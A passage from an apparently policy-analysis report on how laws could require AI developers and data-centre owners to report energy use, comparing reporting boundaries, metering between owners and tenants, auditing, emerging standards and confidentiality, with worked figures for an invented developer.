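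Overhead has two lines because the middle boundary includes only part of it. If the developer published a single overhead figure of 160 million kWh, readers would have to guess how much of it came from experiments, especially if those ran in a less efficient data centre.

The inference lines come to 0.3 Wh per chat answer, 4 Wh per reasoning answer and 100 Wh per agent task, excluding idle capacity and overhead. An average over all requests would be 1.4 Wh, which doesn't match the figure for any of the three types of request.

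### Three designs

| Design | Cost to companies | What readers can compare | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed boundary | Low if narrow, higher if it needs suppliers' data | One total | Moving energy outside the boundary |
| Fixed core, optional additions | Low for the core | The core only | Adding only flattering items |
| Every component separately | Highest, since companies must sort machine time by purpose | Any total built from the lines | Moving energy between lines |

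A single fixed boundary, which Congress chose for the hydrogen tax credit, suits rules that need a definite answer for each product. A narrow boundary is easier for companies to game than a wide one. If the developer in the example relabelled 40 million kWh of its final training run as experiments, its total would fall from 400 million to 360 million kWh under the narrow boundary but stay at 1,000 million kWh under the wide one. However, a wide boundary requires manufacturing energy data, which few chipmakers publish.

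A fixed core with optional additions resembles the "standard EROI" that Murphy and colleagues proposed for energy studies. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* takes a similar approach to voluntary disclosure by AI companies. It ranks energy per token, emissions per token and the region of the data centre as essential, followed by training emissions and PUE, with embodied emissions optional.

Small companies could stop at the core, but companies that disclose more might look worse. Suppose the developer in the example publishes its narrow total of 400 million kWh and adds 300 million for experiments, while a competitor publishes 500 million for the same core and adds nothing. A careless reader would compare 700 with 500 and wrongly conclude that the developer uses more energy. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring companies to report the core figure separately and forbidding them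 to subtract anything from it, such as energy that customers save.

A reporting rule could also require a label for each missing part. In the TokWatt database, Bahi marks each of five parts of the system as counted, approximated, partly counted, not counted or unknown. Such labels would cost companies almost nothing, and readers could at least see when two totals cover different things.

Reporting every component separately extends the modular method that ERDA's fossil energy office used in the 1970s. If a company relabelled 40 million kWh of training energy as experiments, the training figure would still be distorted, but the report would include the energy under experiments. Disputes over boundaries would remain, because lawmakers would have to define each line. For instance, developers might disagree about whether a reinforcement learning run belongs to final training if they later discard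 half of its results. A company could also put awkward items in a line for unassigned energy, so the rule would need to limit the size of that line.

Component reporting is feasible, as Olmo 3 and Moshi show, but it is harder for a company with many products. Suppose a component report cost $500,000 a year, a deliberately high guess. At 8 cents per kWh, the developer in the example spends about $77 million on electricity, so the report would add less than 1% to that bill. The electricity for Olmo 3 would cost about $1 million at the same price, so the report would add about 50%. Component reporting therefore seems the best design for the largest developers, and a short fixed core seems best for the rest.

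### What the owner and the developer each know

A data centre's owner can read the electricity meters but usually can't tell whether the machines are training a model or running a chatbot. A developer that rents the machines knows this but may not know how much electricity they used.

The EU's Code of Practice allows this gap. Developers can claim an exemption from energy disclosure if they lack "critical information from compute or hardware provider", according to the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026). A member of the European Parliament complained that the exemption seems to conflict with the AI Act, and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry. The Ombudsman closed it in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data, according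 to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

The exemption is hard to justify, because the Act already lets developers estimate energy from computing resources. Lawmakers could also make it unnecessary by requiring data centre owners to give meter readings to their tenants. The next table shows how this would work at the data centre that the invented developer shares with two other tenants.

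| Million kWh (invented) | Computing equipment | Share of overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 800 | 160 | 960 |
| Video service | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Bank | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Machines nobody rented | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Whole site | 1,250 | 250 | 1,500 |

1. The owner adds the electricity from the grid to any generated on site, which gives 1,500 million kWh.
2. The owner reads the meters on each tenant's racks and divides the overhead in proportion to those readings.
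3. Each tenant receives a statement with its own row of the table.
4. The developer uses its logs to divide its 800 million kWh among the final training run, experiments, inference and idle capacity.

The developer reports the idle machines it has reserved, and the owner reports the ones nobody has rented. Without that division, each could leave idle machines for the other to report.

### Avoiding double counting

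Adding the site's 1,500 million kWh to the developer's 960 million would count the developer's electricity twice. National totals should therefore use only the site reports, with developers' reports as a breakdown of them. If each developer reported how much electricity it used at each site, a regulator could check that the developers' combined claims for a site did not exceed the site's total.

Several companies along a chain of customers could also report the same energy. An insurer might buy a claims tool from a software company that pays a developer to run the model, and all three could report the same agent task. Corporate carbon accounting already separates a company's purchased services from its own electricity, and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* counts purchased AI as a purchased service. An energy rule could make the same separation and assign each task to whoever runs the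 machines.

According to the same white paper, a model's developer cannot see the traffic when a cloud company offers the model to its own customers. The cloud company would therefore have to report those inference lines, which would require some changes to its accounts. Amazon's and Microsoft's tools for cloud customers break down emissions by service but do not list their AI model services separately.

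For embodied energy, the Green Software Foundation, a membership organisation that writes standards for software emissions, has a formula that allocates a machine's manufacturing emissions among its users. It works equally well for energy:

Embodied energy assigned = total embodied energy × (time reserved / expected life) × (resources reserved / total resources)

The developer in the example reserved all of its machines for one year of an expected five, so it reports 200 × 1/5 × 1, or 40 million kWh. If the machines then stood unrented for a year, no tenant would report that year's 40 million kWh under the formula. The owner would have to report it for the reported amounts to add up to the energy used in manufacturing.

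### Where auditors would check

An auditor could compare most of these lines with records that someone keeps for another purpose:

- the site's total with the utility's bills and purchases of generator fuel
- the tenants' meters with the total for computing equipment
- training lines with logs of chip-hours
- inference lines with the number of tokens in billing records
- the assumed hardware life with purchase and disposal records

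The border between final training and experiments needs the closest attention, because an auditor can't tell the two apart from electricity bills or meter readings. Suppose the developer counts 40 million kWh of final training as experiments and reports only 60 million for the final run. An auditor could trace the released weights back through their saved versions and add up the chip-hours of every run that produced them. If those runs took 88 million chip-hours and each chip with its share of the server drew 1.13 kilowatts, as in Olmo 3's pre-training, they used about 100 million kWh.

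### Standards for measuring AI

A law can adopt an existing standard instead of defining each boundary itself. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* found more than a dozen working groups that claimed to be developing standards for AI emissions, but none of those standards was widely adopted. Most entries in the table come from the G7 French Presidency's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026).

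| Standard | Boundary | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SCI for AI (Green Software Foundation) | Separate scores for developing and using a model, with embodied carbon | Ratified in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Overview of life-cycle impacts and possible measures | Technical report to support later standards |
| ITU-T L.1801 and ETSI ES 204 135 | Training and inference, full life cycle from raw materials | Final draft at ETSI in 2026 |
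| IEEE P7100 | Training and inference, including energy, water, carbon and materials | In preparation |
| CEN/CLC/TR 18145 (Europe) | Inventory of impacts and ways to measure them, without one set boundary | Technical report, 2025 |
| AFNOR Spec 2314 (France) | Training and inference, full life cycle | Pre-standard |

SCI for AI is the furthest developed of the methods written specifically for AI. It extends ISO/IEC 21031:2024, an international standard for software emissions, and calculates a rate:

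Score = (E × I + M) / R

Here E is the energy used, I the emissions per kWh, M the embodied emissions and R the number of functional units. E covers all the hardware a user reserves, including idle capacity. The Green Software Foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose* lists a submission to ISO as scheduled for the second quarter of 2026.

The provider score covers everything from planning and data collection to training, evaluation and synthetic data. The consumer score covers inference, storage, monitoring and software on the user's side. Because the scores are separate, nobody has to forecast how many answers a model will generate before its developer retires it.

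For the provider score, developers can choose whether to divide by FLOP, training tokens or weights. A developer that doubled a model's weights while emissions rose by half would report 25% less carbon per weight. The Green Software Foundation acknowledges that nobody has to verify the scores independently. It also concedes that a rule based on energy alone would be simpler to apply, because kWh are easier to measure, and wouldn't depend on a disputed figure for the local grid. A law could avoid the problem by requiring companies to publish energy use (E) along with the score.

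IEEE P7100 may be more useful for rented machines, because it includes methods for separating AI from other work on shared equipment. The ITU has described a standard in development, apparently L.1801, that builds on its existing methods for life-cycle assessment and avoided emissions. It is meant to help compare AI systems with each other or with other ways of doing a job, and may provide a basis for environmental scores.

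### The European Commission's unfinished method

In November 2024, Kilian Gross of the Commission's AI Office said the Commission could prescribe a method for measuring models' energy use under the AI Act once it had one (Euronews, 2024). The Commission was still collecting evidence in spring 2026, when it held a consultation until May 15 to inform a study and the design of a possible AI energy label (MLex, *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption*, 2026).

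The study covers both development and use. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission considers data on computing resources, electricity and hardware necessary for a full picture, and that it asked companies how easily they could get such data. These data would support a component report, but the consultation does not commit the Commission to one.

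The method may not be a priority for the European Commission. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed energy reporting among the "de-prioritised" rules under the AI Act, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note left open whether the Commission might still adopt such rules that year.

European standards bodies could supply a method instead. The Act requires the Commission to ask them for documents on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, and the French telecoms regulator Arcep (2025) suggested that these could include a common framework for measurement. The Commission must report on progress by August 2028. Whoever drafts such a standard will in effect choose the boundary, so it matters who takes part. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about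 how the standards bodies develop AI standards in general (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Public totals and confidential details

A report that breaks energy use down by component contains more sensitive information than a single total, but the public need not see every figure. Maksimov proposes that American data centres report separate figures for computing, cooling, power delivery, training and inference to the EIA, which could anonymise and aggregate them before publication.

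Publishing only combined totals keeps individual figures confidential more effectively for data centres than for developers. The EIA expects 1,400 responses to its survey, enough to hide most sites in a national total, but only a few companies train frontier models. If a published total of 1,700 million kWh covered just two developers, the one that used 1,000 million could subtract its own figure and learn that its competitor used 700 million.

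Publishing totals for several boundaries also reveals some of the detail. In the worked report, the wide and middle totals differ by 400 million kWh, almost all of it for experiments. A competitor could use that difference to estimate the developer's research effort. The harm this would do is uncertain, since MiniMax and Z.ai have already revealed their spending on research computing in stock market filings.

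*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* suggests that companies could publish a ratio for training, such as emissions per million tokens, without disclosing the training total or the number of tokens. If the developer in the example expected its model to process 100 trillion tokens, its final run would come to 1 Wh per 1,000 tokens. But if it retired the model after 50 trillion, the true figure would be 2 Wh. Only someone who had seen both numbers could correct the published ratio, so a regulator would need them.

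Customers need at least the energy per token for the models they use, and data that only a regulator sees does not give them this. In the white paper's example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on AI, an estimate based on spending alone gives 13.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Estimates based on token counts and typical values for energy and emissions give 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes, and estimates based on Google's published figures give 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes.

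Secrecy is hardest to justify for a site's total electricity use, which reveals little about any one product but matters to the people who share its grid. In September 2026, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention challenging the EU's confidentiality rules for individual data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*). A reasonable rule would publish site totals, each developer's annual total and energy per token, and give the other figures only to regulators and auditors. Regulators could publish those figures after two or three years, when newer chips and models have made them less useful to competitors.

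### How often to revise the boundary

The figures in a report need updating much more often than its boundary. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends that companies state the period in which they measured each figure and replace the figure within two quarters. This makes sense for quantities that change quickly, such as the energy used by Google's median prompt.

Frequent changes to the boundary would make trends hard to follow. If a law first used the middle boundary and then added experiments and their overhead, the developer's reported total would rise from 600 to 960 million kWh even if its electricity use stayed the same. Companies could show the effect of the change by publishing both totals for one year. If they reported each component separately, readers could recalculate the earlier years themselves, as long as the component definitions stayed the same.

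Agents make it harder to keep the functional unit fixed. Suppose that in the following year, customers delegate half as many tasks to the invented developer's agents, but each task is much longer and uses 500 Wh instead of 100 Wh. The energy reported for agents rises from 200 to 500 million kWh, and energy per task rises fivefold. The agents may still have become more efficient if each task now does the work of ten old ones. Energy per token could stay the same.

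Tokens are a more stable unit, but different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Energy per successfully completed task would be more informative, but according to the white paper, auditors have no accepted way to measure output quality. A rule could therefore require the total kWh for agents, along with the number of tasks and the numbers of new, stored and output tokens. Legislators could later replace tasks or tokens with other units without interrupting the record of total energy use.

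The rule also needs a separate line for electricity used by the developer's own research agents. Readers could then count it as inference or as development, and reporting could begin before that question was settled.

Legislators could review the list of AI task types about every two years, similar to the interval planned for the EU's data-centre label. They could review it sooner if the energy reported as unassigned grew beyond a tenth of a typical developer's total, because companies would then probably be doing a kind of work that the categories no longer covered.
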